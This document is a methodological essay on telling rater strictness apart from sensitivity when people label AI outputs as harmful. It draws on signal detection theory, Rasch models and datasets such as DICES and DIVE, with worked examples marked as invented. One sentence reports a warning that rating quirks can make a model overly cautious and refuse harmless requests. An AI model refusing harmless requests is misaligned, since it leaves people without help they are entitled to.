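# Separating Rater Strictness from Rater Sensitivity in Safety Annotation

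## What a difference in harm ratings can mean

Safety annotation means judging whether an AI system's outputs are harmful. Raters, who may be crowd workers or trained specialists, read a chatbot's reply or look at a generated image and mark it safe or unsafe, or give it a score. Developers use these judgments to test and train their systems. Raters often disagree, and some of the disagreement is between groups, with one group calling more outputs harmful than another that rated the same material. Such a gap has several possible causes. Most of the tools for telling them apart come from psychology and educational testing, where a similar problem arises when examiners give the same essay different marks.

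*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person told a chatbot they wanted to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of 104 raters, all in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among the 25 White raters and 70% among the 23 Black raters.

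Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence against Black Americans explain the gap. They may well be right, in which case the gap should be wide where a conversation touches that history and narrow elsewhere. But the same two percentages could also result if the Black raters in this pool were more likely to call a conversation unsafe whatever its subject, or if one of the groups had answered more haphazardly. The groups are also small, so a 95% interval for the gap, using the normal approximation, runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

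### Three readings of one gap

Separating such explanations requires a model of how raters arrive at their ratings. Most statistical treatments start from a latent harm scale, an unobserved continuum from harmless to very harmful on which every rated item has a place. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) describe the rating process in two steps in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. First, item i has an underlying harm Vᵢ, which rater j perceives as Vᵢⱼ = fⱼ(Vᵢ), where the function fⱼ is specific to that rater. Second, a response function gives the probability that the rater's score Sᵢⱼ is at least k, given the perceived harm. This probability never falls as perceived harm rises. The analyst observes only the scores and has to infer everything else.

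Suppose two groups of raters each rank a hundred conversations from least to most harmful. In the simplest case, their rankings are identical and the groups differ only in where they start to say "harmful". That point is the decision threshold, or criterion. A rater with a low threshold is strict, which means only that they readily call items harmful. The stricter group flags everything the other group flags, plus the conversations between the two thresholds.

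Groups can also share a threshold but differ in sensitivity, which is how well a rater's ratings separate more harmful items from less harmful ones. The less sensitive group rates some mild conversations above the threshold and some harmful ones below it. Whether that group flags more or fewer conversations overall depends on the material. When most conversations are mild, the group wrongly flags more mild ones than it misses harmful ones, so its flag rate is higher even though its threshold is the same.

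Finally, a perceived-harm shift is a difference in how harmful the items appear to each group. It can be uniform, so that every conversation looks somewhat worse to one group. Or it can be specific to some items, so that conversations about race, say, look worse to one group while those about medicine look the same to both. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, a uniform shift belongs to the perception function fⱼ and a threshold to the response function. An item-specific shift requires perception to depend on content as well as on Vᵢ, because two conversations with the same underlying harm now look unequally harmful to one of the groups.

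The numbers in the next table are invented. Two groups rate the same 100 conversations, half of them about race. Group A flags 30 and group B flags 45. Each row for group B shows a different possible breakdown of those 45.

| Invented example: conversations flagged | Harmless (40) | Borderline (30) | Clearly harmful (30) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Group B, lower decision threshold | 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 |
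| Group B, lower sensitivity | 15 | 14 | 16 | 45 |
| Group B, uniform perceived-harm shift | 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Group B, perceived-harm shift on race only | 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 |

Sorting the flags by degree of harm reveals a loss of sensitivity, because a less sensitive group B flags far more of the harmless conversations than group A and fewer of the clearly harmful ones. The remaining rows have identical counts, so this sorting can't distinguish them. The analyst can detect an item-specific shift only by sorting by topic too. In the invented case, group B flags 30 of the 50 conversations about race, group A flags 15, and the groups match on the other 50. Even sorting by topic can't distinguish a uniform shift from a lower threshold, because making every item look one step worse puts the same items over the threshold as lowering it by one step.

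The columns also rely on a reference label, which is a decision by someone outside the two groups about which conversations are harmless. That person has a decision threshold too.

For *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating disability-related harms in language models, four annotators scored prompts for harmfulness. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Either different thresholds or a uniform shift would produce this pattern. But the correlation compares category averages, which can hide differences on individual prompts, and each annotator's highest-rated categories matched that person's own experience of disability. This second finding hints at an item-specific shift and is a little hard to reconcile with the near-identical rankings.

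Researchers sometimes use the raw labels to choose one explanation for a difference in ratings. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, a corpus of social media posts that annotators labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of those they were divided only between hate speech and offensive. The study takes this concentration to be consistent with "genuine threshold disagreement". It is also consistent with the other explanations, because a little blur in a rater's judgment or a small change in perceived harm is enough to flip a label near a boundary, but seldom elsewhere.

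Comparisons with experts have a similar problem. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) had crowd raters score AI-generated images for harm from 0 to 4. White raters gave scores of 3 or more less often than other ethnic groups, and when they did, they contradicted the expert labels least. Rastogi and colleagues infer that White raters may be better at discerning severity. A high threshold alone could produce the same result, because a rater who gives high scores only to the worst images will seldom disagree with an expert about them. Thresholds are a harder explanation to apply to women, who gave high scores more often than men and still disagreed with the experts slightly less. A group that was only stricter would ordinarily disagree more.

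### Severity, sensitivity and bias

Researchers who study raters use a few words in opposite senses, and "severity" causes the most confusion. Many-facet Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, place the rated texts, the survey questions and the raters on one scale, measured in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds). Each rater receives a severity parameter. A severe examiner gives low marks. But when the mark measures hatefulness, a low mark means that the rater found little wrong, so the most "severe" rater flags the least. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that raters with higher severity are less likely to find features of hate speech in a comment, because their thresholds are higher.

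Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, call the negative of severity "sensitivity", meaning an annotator's readiness to see hate speech relative to other annotators. They avoid the word "bias" because it suggests that the annotator departs from a true label, and they doubt that hate speech has one. They also concede that "sensitivity" invites talk of overly sensitive annotators. Even with these definitions, the wording can confuse readers. At one point the paper describes Black and white annotators as "more lenient" toward comments about their own group, which, as examiners use the term, means that these annotators gave those comments higher hatefulness ratings.

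Signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from noise, uses "sensitivity" in a different sense. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the standard definitions: sensitivity is how well a judge separates signal from noise, and the criterion, also called bias, is the strength of evidence at which the judge says yes. Someone who flags every item has no sensitivity in this sense, but has the maximum in the sense used by Sachdeva and colleagues.

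| Where | Word | Meaning there | Term in the present vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection theory, as in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* | sensitivity | separating signal from noise | sensitivity |
| The same | criterion, bias | evidence needed before saying yes | decision threshold |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | severity of a rater | high value: flags less | severity parameter; a high value means low strictness |
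| Sachdeva and colleagues | sensitivity | negative of severity: readiness to flag | strictness |
| Rastogi and colleagues, 2024 | sensitivity | mostly, giving higher harm scores | strictness or a perceived-harm shift |
| Homan and colleagues | sensitive to harm | ratings react more to the degree of harm | closer to sensitivity |
| Mishra and colleagues | severity | how harmful an item is | position on the latent harm scale |
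| The same | responsiveness | how well scores order and separate items by harm | close to sensitivity |

The labels in the right-hand column need caution because a Rasch severity parameter, though it behaves like a threshold in the equations, reflects anything that makes a rater flag more or less across all items, including a uniform shift in how much harm the rater perceives.

### What the ratings are for

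Whether a gap in harm ratings is a fault depends on how the ratings will be used. One common use is to train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgments to score outputs. Its scores then guide the training of another system. Raters can judge one output on its own (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). A rater who is strict about everything is strict about both outputs in a pair, so general strictness has little effect on pairwise choices. Poor sensitivity and item-specific shifts in strictness still affect those choices. With pointwise ratings, all of these differences end up in the training data.

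Developers often pool many people's ratings into one label or training set without keeping a record of who gave which rating. The threshold for labeling something harmful then depends partly on who the raters were. Mishra and colleagues warn that quirks in how people use a rating scale can pass into the training objective and make a model overly cautious, so that it might, for example, refuse harmless requests.

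The instructions to raters matter as much as the use of the ratings. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief written down in guidelines, which suits a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions about hate speech vary. Röttger and colleagues argue that much language data neither records a range of beliefs in a usable way nor reflects one belief consistently.

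Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group received the criteria question with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. Asking about criteria with only a short definition therefore did not raise agreement, and annotators without detailed rules seem to have fallen back on their own views. Kappa does not show how the guidelines raised agreement. They may have moved everyone to one threshold, changed what people noticed in the posts, or made them more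 careful.

Under prescriptive labelling, a difference in thresholds is an error. The rules are supposed to fix the threshold, so a group that flags more than they warrant has misapplied them, unless the rules were unclear. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in this setting as a reason to retrain the annotators or rewrite the guidelines. Under descriptive labelling, the same difference may be information, because how much harm a person will tolerate is part of the opinion the researcher set out to record. But one rater may simply read "somewhat harmful" as a stronger phrase than another does, and without a specified right answer it is difficult to tell a real difference of belief from a mistake. Low sensitivity caused by inattention is a problem under either kind of instruction. When low sensitivity appears only in comparison with an expert's labels, it can also mean that a group ranks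 the items by a different and defensible idea of harm.

### Three datasets

The lynching conversation belongs to DICES-350, a set of 350 multi-turn conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 raters in the United States, each of whom rated all 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 36,400 conversation-level ratings from 104 raters, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Both 123 and 104 appear in the literature as the number of raters. The filter was sensible, but a rater who marks everything safe could in principle be attentive and have an extremely high threshold for calling a conversation unsafe, so such filtering may narrow the range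 of strictness that an analyst later tries to measure.

Each rater judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 safety criteria covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, answering yes, no or unsure to each. The overall rating was unsafe if any answer was yes, and unsure if there was no yes but at least one unsure. Two people can therefore both rate a reply unsafe while objecting to different things. About 33% of the overall ratings were unsafe. The questions read like policy criteria, but Aroyo and colleagues wanted to record diverse opinions, so the data falls somewhere between prescriptive and descriptive labelling.

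DICES-350 also has a safety label from in-house experts for each conversation. This label differs from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. Only the expert label was unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd's was unsafe in 4%. Most raters look lenient compared with the experts, but this may reflect the experts' threshold as much as the raters'.

The image-safety dataset of Rastogi and colleagues pairs 1,000 text prompts with the images that AI models generated from them. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes its later release, named DIVE, which has 637 raters after quality checks. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair has about 32 ratings. Raters scored harm from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely),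 once for themselves and once for how others would see it. In the 2024 analysis, the gap between Black and White raters was larger for harm to oneself (means of 1.2 and 0.77) than for harm to others (1.35 and 1.15).

Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image safe, unsafe or unsure, and the 2024 analysis takes their most common answer as a binary reference label. The diverse raters were stricter than these experts, the reverse of the pattern in DICES. About a quarter of the images were safe to most of the experts but unsafe to the diverse raters. Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which the trained raters had split, so the set has a higher share of disputed images than its source. Small differences in threshold have large effects on disputed images, and everyone's ratings will separate safe from unsafe less sharply than they would on obvious cases.

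Measuring Hate Speech is much larger and contains no AI outputs. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and had 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, rate them in August and September 2019. The workers answered ten survey items: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and a summary question on hate speech. A Rasch model combines the answers into a continuous score that runs from supportive speech through neutral and hostile speech to calls for genocide. This is the most fully developed latent scale of the three datasets, but it measures hatefulness, which is narrower than harm.

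The corpus also records raters' identities and the groups each comment targets, so researchers can look for item-specific shifts. Each worker saw only 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set, so two workers' raw flag rates can differ simply because they read different comments.

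## Collecting ratings that allow the separation

### Overlap between raters

Groups that judge the same items are the easiest to compare. In a fully crossed design, such as DICES-350, every rater judges every item, so a gap between two groups' flag rates cannot come from differences in the items they judged. The design also gives each group a flag rate for every conversation, which helps when looking for item-specific shifts. However, it takes a lot of rater time. Aroyo and colleagues report a median of 120 seconds per conversation, or nearly twelve hours for each of their 123 raters. In their larger set, DICES-990, each of the 173 raters judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

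Partial designs fail when the parts don't overlap. In an invented example, group A flags 30% of batch 1 and group B flags 45% of batch 2, and the batches share no items. A simple Rasch model sets the log-odds that rater j flags item i at θᵢ − αⱼ, where θᵢ is the item's harm and αⱼ is the rater's severity parameter (here a high value means the rater flags less). If the items within a batch are all alike, the two flag rates correspond to −0.85 and −0.20 logits. The 0.65-logit difference could come from lower severity parameters in group B, greater harm in batch 2, or any mixture of the two. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because adding a constant to every θ in batch 2 and to every α in group B leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Having both groups rate a shared set of items would help separate the two explanations.

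| Invented example: share flagged | A on batch 1 | B on batch 2 | A on shared items | B on shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B is stricter | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Batch 2 is more harmful | 30% | 45% | 30% | 30% |

The shared items need to resemble the other items. If the shared items were all about race, a shift in perceived harm on that topic would look like general strictness and distort the comparison of the two batches.

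Software will produce estimates even without a link. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch program Facets, the program then reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions and warns that the data fall into separate subsets. Having several raters per item does not guarantee a link. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend three to five raters per output but add that this is insufficient if one group of raters scores items that nobody else scores.

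Raters can be linked with relatively few ratings. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) compares three plans for 12 judges marking three essays by each of 32 examinees. The complete plan takes 1,152 ratings, a rotating plan takes 180, and a minimal plan takes 96, with one rating per essay. The minimal plan still links the judges because different judges mark each examinee's three essays, which are assumed to reflect the same ability. Its estimates are imprecise, and the idea is awkward to apply to safety work. Three raters could each answer a different question about one chatbot reply, but their answers need not reflect a single level of harm, since a reply can be both politically loaded and accurate.

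Measuring Hate Speech has a sturdier design. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, put comments into groups of four and sent each group to four different batches, so an ordinary comment got about four ratings. Every batch also included six reference comments from a common pool, and each comment in that pool received 500 to 1,200 ratings. The researchers checked that all raters and comments formed one connected network, with at most six steps between any two.

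Separating strictness from sensitivity requires precise estimates for raters, and sparse designs harm these estimates most. Winsteps' *Missing and sparse data considerations* quotes a simulation study by Wind and Jones (2018) in which shrinking the link disturbed the estimates for raters more than those for examinees or tasks. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* adds that incomplete designs make it difficult to detect differential rater functioning, in which a rater's severity parameter varies with the kind of item. With four ratings per comment, an analyst can compare two groups of raters across many comments on a topic such as religion, but rarely on a single comment.

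If nobody notices a missing link until the end, the analyst has to add an assumption. In *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, Linacre (2013) mentions two: that the sets of judges are equally lenient on average, or that the sets of performances are equally good. The first is no use for comparing the strictness of rater groups, because it assumes they are equal. The second is reasonable if the organisers assigned items to the groups at random, and it gets safer as the batches grow. Linacre prefers to start the analysis with the first ratings that come in, while raters or items can still be reassigned.

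### Range of items

Threshold differences show up only on items near the thresholds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rater's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and that rater B's threshold is half a unit lower than rater A's. On an item at A's threshold, A says "harmful" 50% of the time and B 69%. Both flag an item three units above A's threshold more than 99% of the time, and an item three units below it less than 1% of the time. The two raters would therefore agree almost perfectly on a test set made up only of clearly harmful and clearly harmless items.

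A set with only mild items cannot show whether a rater who flags more of them is stricter or noisier. If rater A flags 16% of them and rater B flags 30%, B's threshold could be about half a unit lower, or B's impressions could be almost twice as noisy. Telling these apart requires harmful items, because a noisier rater misses more of them.

Rasch models also need some disorder in the data. Linacre (2013) explains that a rater with the highest possible score gets an infinite estimate, and that if two sets of items never change places in anyone's ratings, the data show which set ranks higher but not by how much. Borderline items provide the reversals needed to estimate that distance.

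Harmful content is rare, so researchers have to enrich their samples with it. Kennedy and colleagues put hate speech at under 1% of online comments, and used a model trained on a pilot set to oversample comments it scored as hateful or supportive. In DICES-350, experts rated just over 40% of conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme.

Estimating an item-specific shift also requires items that vary in harm within each topic. About 22% of the DICES-350 conversations (77) concern race, and about 7% (around 25) are medical. Most of the benign conversations are banter, so benign conversations about race must be fairly scarce. Comparing conversations about race with the rest therefore partly compares more harmful items with less harmful ones, and a difference in sensitivity could be mistaken for a reaction to the topic.

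### Scales, repeats and layout

A yes/no question gives one hit rate (the share of harmful items flagged) and one false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items flagged) per rater. These two rates are enough to compute d-prime, the usual index of sensitivity, but not to test the assumptions behind it. A scale from 0 to 4 has four thresholds, so it gives four pairs of rates, which trace a curve. As Miyoshi explains for perceptual detection, an asymmetric curve contradicts the common assumption that impressions vary equally whether or not the signal is present.

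Ordinal scales also record degree, which a count of yes votes captures poorly. Kennedy and colleagues found that raters' agreement on a single hate speech question explained 36% of the variance in their ten-question score. However, people use the same scale differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed the seven-point scores that 15 trained raters gave to AI-written summaries. Most of the raters seldom used the lower end of the scale, and one tended towards the middle.

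Combining several yes/no questions into one label needs care because it can make a careless rater look strict. Under the DICES rule, one yes among the 16 questions in DICES-350 is enough for an unsafe rating. A rater who accidentally ticked yes on 2% of questions, independently each time, would label about 28% of entirely harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). DICES-990 has 24 questions, so its rates of unsafe ratings are not directly comparable with those of DICES-350.

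Showing raters some items twice measures how consistent each rater is. This helps distinguish careless raters from those with a different idea of harm, who will mostly repeat their earlier answers. If a rater changes 20% of their answers on 50 repeated items, the 95% interval extends about 11 percentage points either side of that figure. The repeats should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier answers, and they should include borderline items, where inconsistency is most likely to appear.

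The layout of the task also affects how annotators label. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. When both labels appeared on one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, they marked 33.5% as hate speech. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, the hate speech rate was 46.6% when annotators were asked about hate speech before offensive language, and 39.3% when the order was reversed.

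If two demographic groups had used different versions, those seven points would have looked like a difference in strictness. Every group should therefore get the same screens, in the same order or in separately randomised orders. The flag rates don't show whether the layout changed thresholds, attention or how people understood the words. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue in the second pass through the tweets, which would also lower sensitivity.

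### Sources of a reference label

Signal detection analysis needs a reference label. This can come from raters trained to apply a written policy, such as the five who labeled the images in DIVE. These raters can agree closely, but partly because they share the same training, and their labels depend on where the policy sets the threshold for a violation. If a group objects to something the policy permits, its objections will count as false alarms, however consistent they are.

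Experts have knowledge that a crowd may lack, for example of coded slurs or medical dangers, but they are usually few and often close to the organisation that wrote the policy. The DICES experts define rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations for machine learning systems. One of them labelled each conversation, and a pool of five then verified the label. Checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a verified label probably reflects the first expert's threshold more than a vote among six independent judges would.

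The rest of the crowd can also serve as the reference. The rater or group being evaluated has to be left out, because otherwise its own votes help define the right answer. If five people label by tossing coins, each matches the majority of the five 69% of the time, but matches any other individual only half the time. Niu, Bradley and colleagues correlated each of five raters with the remaining four on 100 conversations from DICES-350, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, and found correlations from 0.34 to 0.51. A reference that noisy makes all raters look less sensitive than they are.

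If Black raters and White raters are each scored against everyone else, the two groups have different references, and each reference includes the other group. Scoring both against the raters who belong to neither group, with every remaining group weighted equally, avoids this problem. The resulting label still depends on those raters' perceptions, and the cutoff that turns their votes into a label is another decision threshold. Since results can change with the reference, it is useful to collect more than one.

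### Precision and sample size

Take one rater who judges 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, with a hit rate H of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.30. Converting both to standard normal scores, z(H) = 0.84 and z(F) = −0.52, gives a d-prime of 1.37. Its approximate standard error is

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (N₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N₀ φ(z(F))²) ]

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless items and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The two terms are 0.16 / (100 × 0.280²) = 0.0204 and 0.21 / (100 × 0.348²) = 0.0174, so the standard error is √0.0378, or about 0.19. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.99 to 1.75.

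If the errors of two such raters are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times larger, about 0.27. An observed difference then has to exceed 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level, and a true difference has to be about 0.77 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the threshold held at a fixed distance from the midpoint between the two distributions, a difference that large means that hits fall from 80% to 68% and false alarms rise from 30% to 44%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

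Miller tabulated the distribution of d-prime and found that the standard confidence interval is quite accurate with 50 to 100 trials per condition. Many annotation projects collect fewer. A DIVE rater sees about 50 images, and if half were harmful, the formula would give a standard error of 0.39 at the same hit and false-alarm rates. For a Measuring Hate Speech worker with 26 comments, it would be 0.54. Data like these can support comparisons between groups, but seldom between two individuals.

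Comparing groups brings in two more sources of chance. The raters are a sample from each group, and another 25 people would have had other thresholds. The items are a sample too, and the gap between the groups may be wide on some and absent on others. With J raters per group who all judge the same I items, the variance of the gap in flag rates is approximately

2σ_R² / J + σ_G² / I + 2σ_E² / (IJ)

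Here σ_R is the standard deviation of flag rates among raters in one group, σ_G is the standard deviation of the gap across items, and σ_E is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in single ratings. Suppose these are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35 (invented values), with 25 raters per group and 200 items. The standard error is then 4.5 percentage points. If an analyst treated the 5,000 ratings in each group as independent, the calculated standard error would be only 0.9 points at a flag rate near 30%, and the analyst would find significant differences too often.

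Doubling the raters in this example lowers the standard error to 3.4 points, while doubling the items lowers it only to 4.4. Items matter more for a narrow topic. With 25 medical conversations, the item term is nearly as large as the rater term, and the standard error rises to 6.2 points. Recruiting more raters would not remove the part of this error that comes from having only 25 conversations. The same reasoning applies to d-prime, because its group averages also depend on which raters took part and which items they rated.

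### Filtering out careless raters

Most projects discard some raters before the analysis, and the criterion they use can remove the differences under study. The riskiest criterion is frequent disagreement with the majority. Suppose ordinary inconsistency makes everyone differ from the majority vote on about 15% of items, and a minority group's lower threshold adds another 15%. A cutoff of 25% would then exclude most of that group, including its most careful members, and those who remained would be the ones whose thresholds resemble the majority's.

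Aroyo and colleagues filtered raters on speed and uniform answers, not on disagreement. They removed 13 of the 173 raters in DICES-990 and 19 raters in DICES-350. The DICES-350 exclusions were still uneven across groups. Comparing the published counts before and after filtering shows that they removed 14 of 61 men but 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters and 5 of 30 White raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Men may have rushed more. But if some of the removed men had marked everything safe because they believed it was, the filter made the remaining men look stricter.

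Measuring Hate Speech used more filters, some of which bear directly on thresholds and perceptions. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports excluding raters who had an extreme severity parameter, worked too fast, had a suspicious internet address, failed to notice which groups the comments targeted, or had poor infit. Infit compares the randomness in a rater's answers with the randomness the Rasch model expects, and a value of 1 means they match. The project kept raters with infit between 0.37 and 1.9.

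Sachdeva and colleagues report that 8,472 of 11,143 raters remained after all these steps. Kennedy and colleagues report 8,472 after filtering only on infit and the share of comments in which a rater identified a target, and 7,619 after the other exclusions. Anyone who reuses the corpus should therefore check which filters were applied to their copy.

The target filter has a good rationale because workers who reported no target skipped most of the remaining questions. A cluster of these workers found a target in only one of their 26 comments, although at least six had one. Filtering out extreme severity parameters removes the strictest and most lenient raters by design. Infit is harder to judge because a rater who consistently finds comments about one group far worse than other raters do will depart from the model's predictions, which raises infit just as random clicking does. Infit also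 misses some poor rating habits. Jin and Eckes (2022) found it unsuitable for identifying raters who overuse the middle of a scale.

Safer filters exclude raters based on evidence that has little to do with their strictness, such as impossibly fast responses, contradictory answers to repeated items, or errors on factual questions about the text. Whichever filter is used, the published results should include the number of raters excluded from each group and the main comparison run both with and without them.

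## Signal detection analysis against a reference label

When every item has a reference label, an analyst can calculate each rater's hit and false-alarm rates. The analyst can then use signal detection theory to estimate the rater's sensitivity and threshold separately from these two rates.

### Two distributions and a criterion

Impressions of an item's harmfulness vary. *A missed opportunity* (Merritt, 2026), a guide to signal detection for prejudice researchers, explains that people see the same scenario differently, and that one person's reaction also changes with mood and attention. The standard model assumes that impressions of harmless items follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that impressions of harmful items follow the same distribution shifted to a higher mean. The distance between the two means, called d-prime (d′), measures sensitivity.

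The rater flags every item whose impression exceeds a threshold t. Because the distributions overlap, any threshold produces some errors. The false-alarm rate F is the part of the harmless distribution above t, and the hit rate H is the part of the harmful distribution above t:

F = 1 − Φ(t) and H = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If z is its inverse, the two equations give t = −z(F) and

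d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Researchers usually report the threshold as its distance from the midpoint between the two means, which is the criterion c:

c = t − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

When the criterion c is 0, the rater misses harmful items at the same rate as they flag harmless ones. A negative c indicates a strict rater and a positive c a lenient one, but c would change in the same way if the rater perceived every item as more or less harmful by the same amount.

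### Three groups with two flag rates

In the following invented example, three groups rate the same items, half of which have a harmful reference label.

| Invented example | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 55% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.13 | 36.5% | 1.38 | 0.44 |
| Group C | 0.48 | 0.25 | 36.5% | 0.62 | 0.36 |

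Groups B and C both flag 18.5 percentage points fewer items than group A, but for different reasons. Group B separates harmful from harmless items as well as group A does but has a higher threshold, so it could match group A's results by lowering that threshold. Group C is much worse at separating them. If it lowered its threshold until it flagged 55% of the items, as group A does, it would catch 67% of the harmful items and wrongly flag 43% of the harmless ones.

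Comparing c between groups is harder when their sensitivity differs. Group C is much less strict than group A as measured by c, but only slightly less strict when the threshold is measured from the mean of the harmless items (0.67 for group C and 0.52 for group A). Most of the gap in c arises because group C's harmful distribution lies closer to its harmless one, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. Published comparisons should therefore include the hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′ and c.

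Accuracy, the share of ratings that match the reference, mixes sensitivity with threshold and depends on the proportion of harmful items. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, gives an example from speed dating. Men and women are equally good at telling whether a partner is interested (d′ = 0.5), but men say yes more readily (c = −0.3 against +0.3). When 15% of partners are interested, the women are right 67.5% of the time and the men 51.4%. On a benchmark with mostly positive cases, accuracy instead favors raters who say yes more readily. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that judges building damage from images, notes that a readiness to call buildings unsafe can raise accuracy on such a benchmark even if discrimination gets worse.

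### The ROC curve and graded ratings

Moving a rater's threshold while holding d′ fixed traces a curve of hit rate (H) against false-alarm rate (F), called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Its equation is H = Φ[z(F) + d′]. Groups A and B lie on almost the same curve, with group B closer to the corner where raters flag nothing. Group C lies on a lower curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item looks worse to the rater than a randomly chosen harmless one. It equals Φ(d′/√2), which is about 0.83 for groups A and B and 0.67 for group C.

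To get several points on this curve from graded ratings, the analyst counts scores of 1 or more as flags, then scores of 2 or more, and so on. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, describes graded ratings as the product of an ordered set of criteria.

The usual assumption that ratings of harmful and harmless items have equal spread is doubtful, since the harmful items may range from mild insults to explicit threats while the harmless ones all look much alike. The next table shows an invented rater using a scale from 0 to 4. The rater's impressions of harmful items have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25, and those of harmless items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

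| Invented example: scores counted as flags | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.10 | −1.05 |
| 2 or more | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.25 | −0.38 |
| 3 or more | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.98 |

The rater's d′ rises from 1.10 to 1.55 as the cutoff rises, although the impressions behind the scores are the same. If two groups had these impressions but answered a yes/no question with different thresholds, the stricter group would appear less sensitive, and the yes/no data alone would not show that the thresholds caused the difference.

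With graded ratings, the analyst can plot z(H) against z(F). The points fall on a line whose slope s is the spread of the harmless distribution divided by that of the harmful one, here 0.8. A slope below 1 means that impressions of harmful items vary more. The index d_a adjusts for this:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

It equals 1.33 at every cutoff in the table. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead. That version gives a different value at each cutoff.

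### Rates of 0 and 1

A rater who flags no harmless items has a false-alarm rate of 0, which makes z(F) minus infinity and d′ infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can recognise AI teammates, applies this correction when a rate is 0 or 1.

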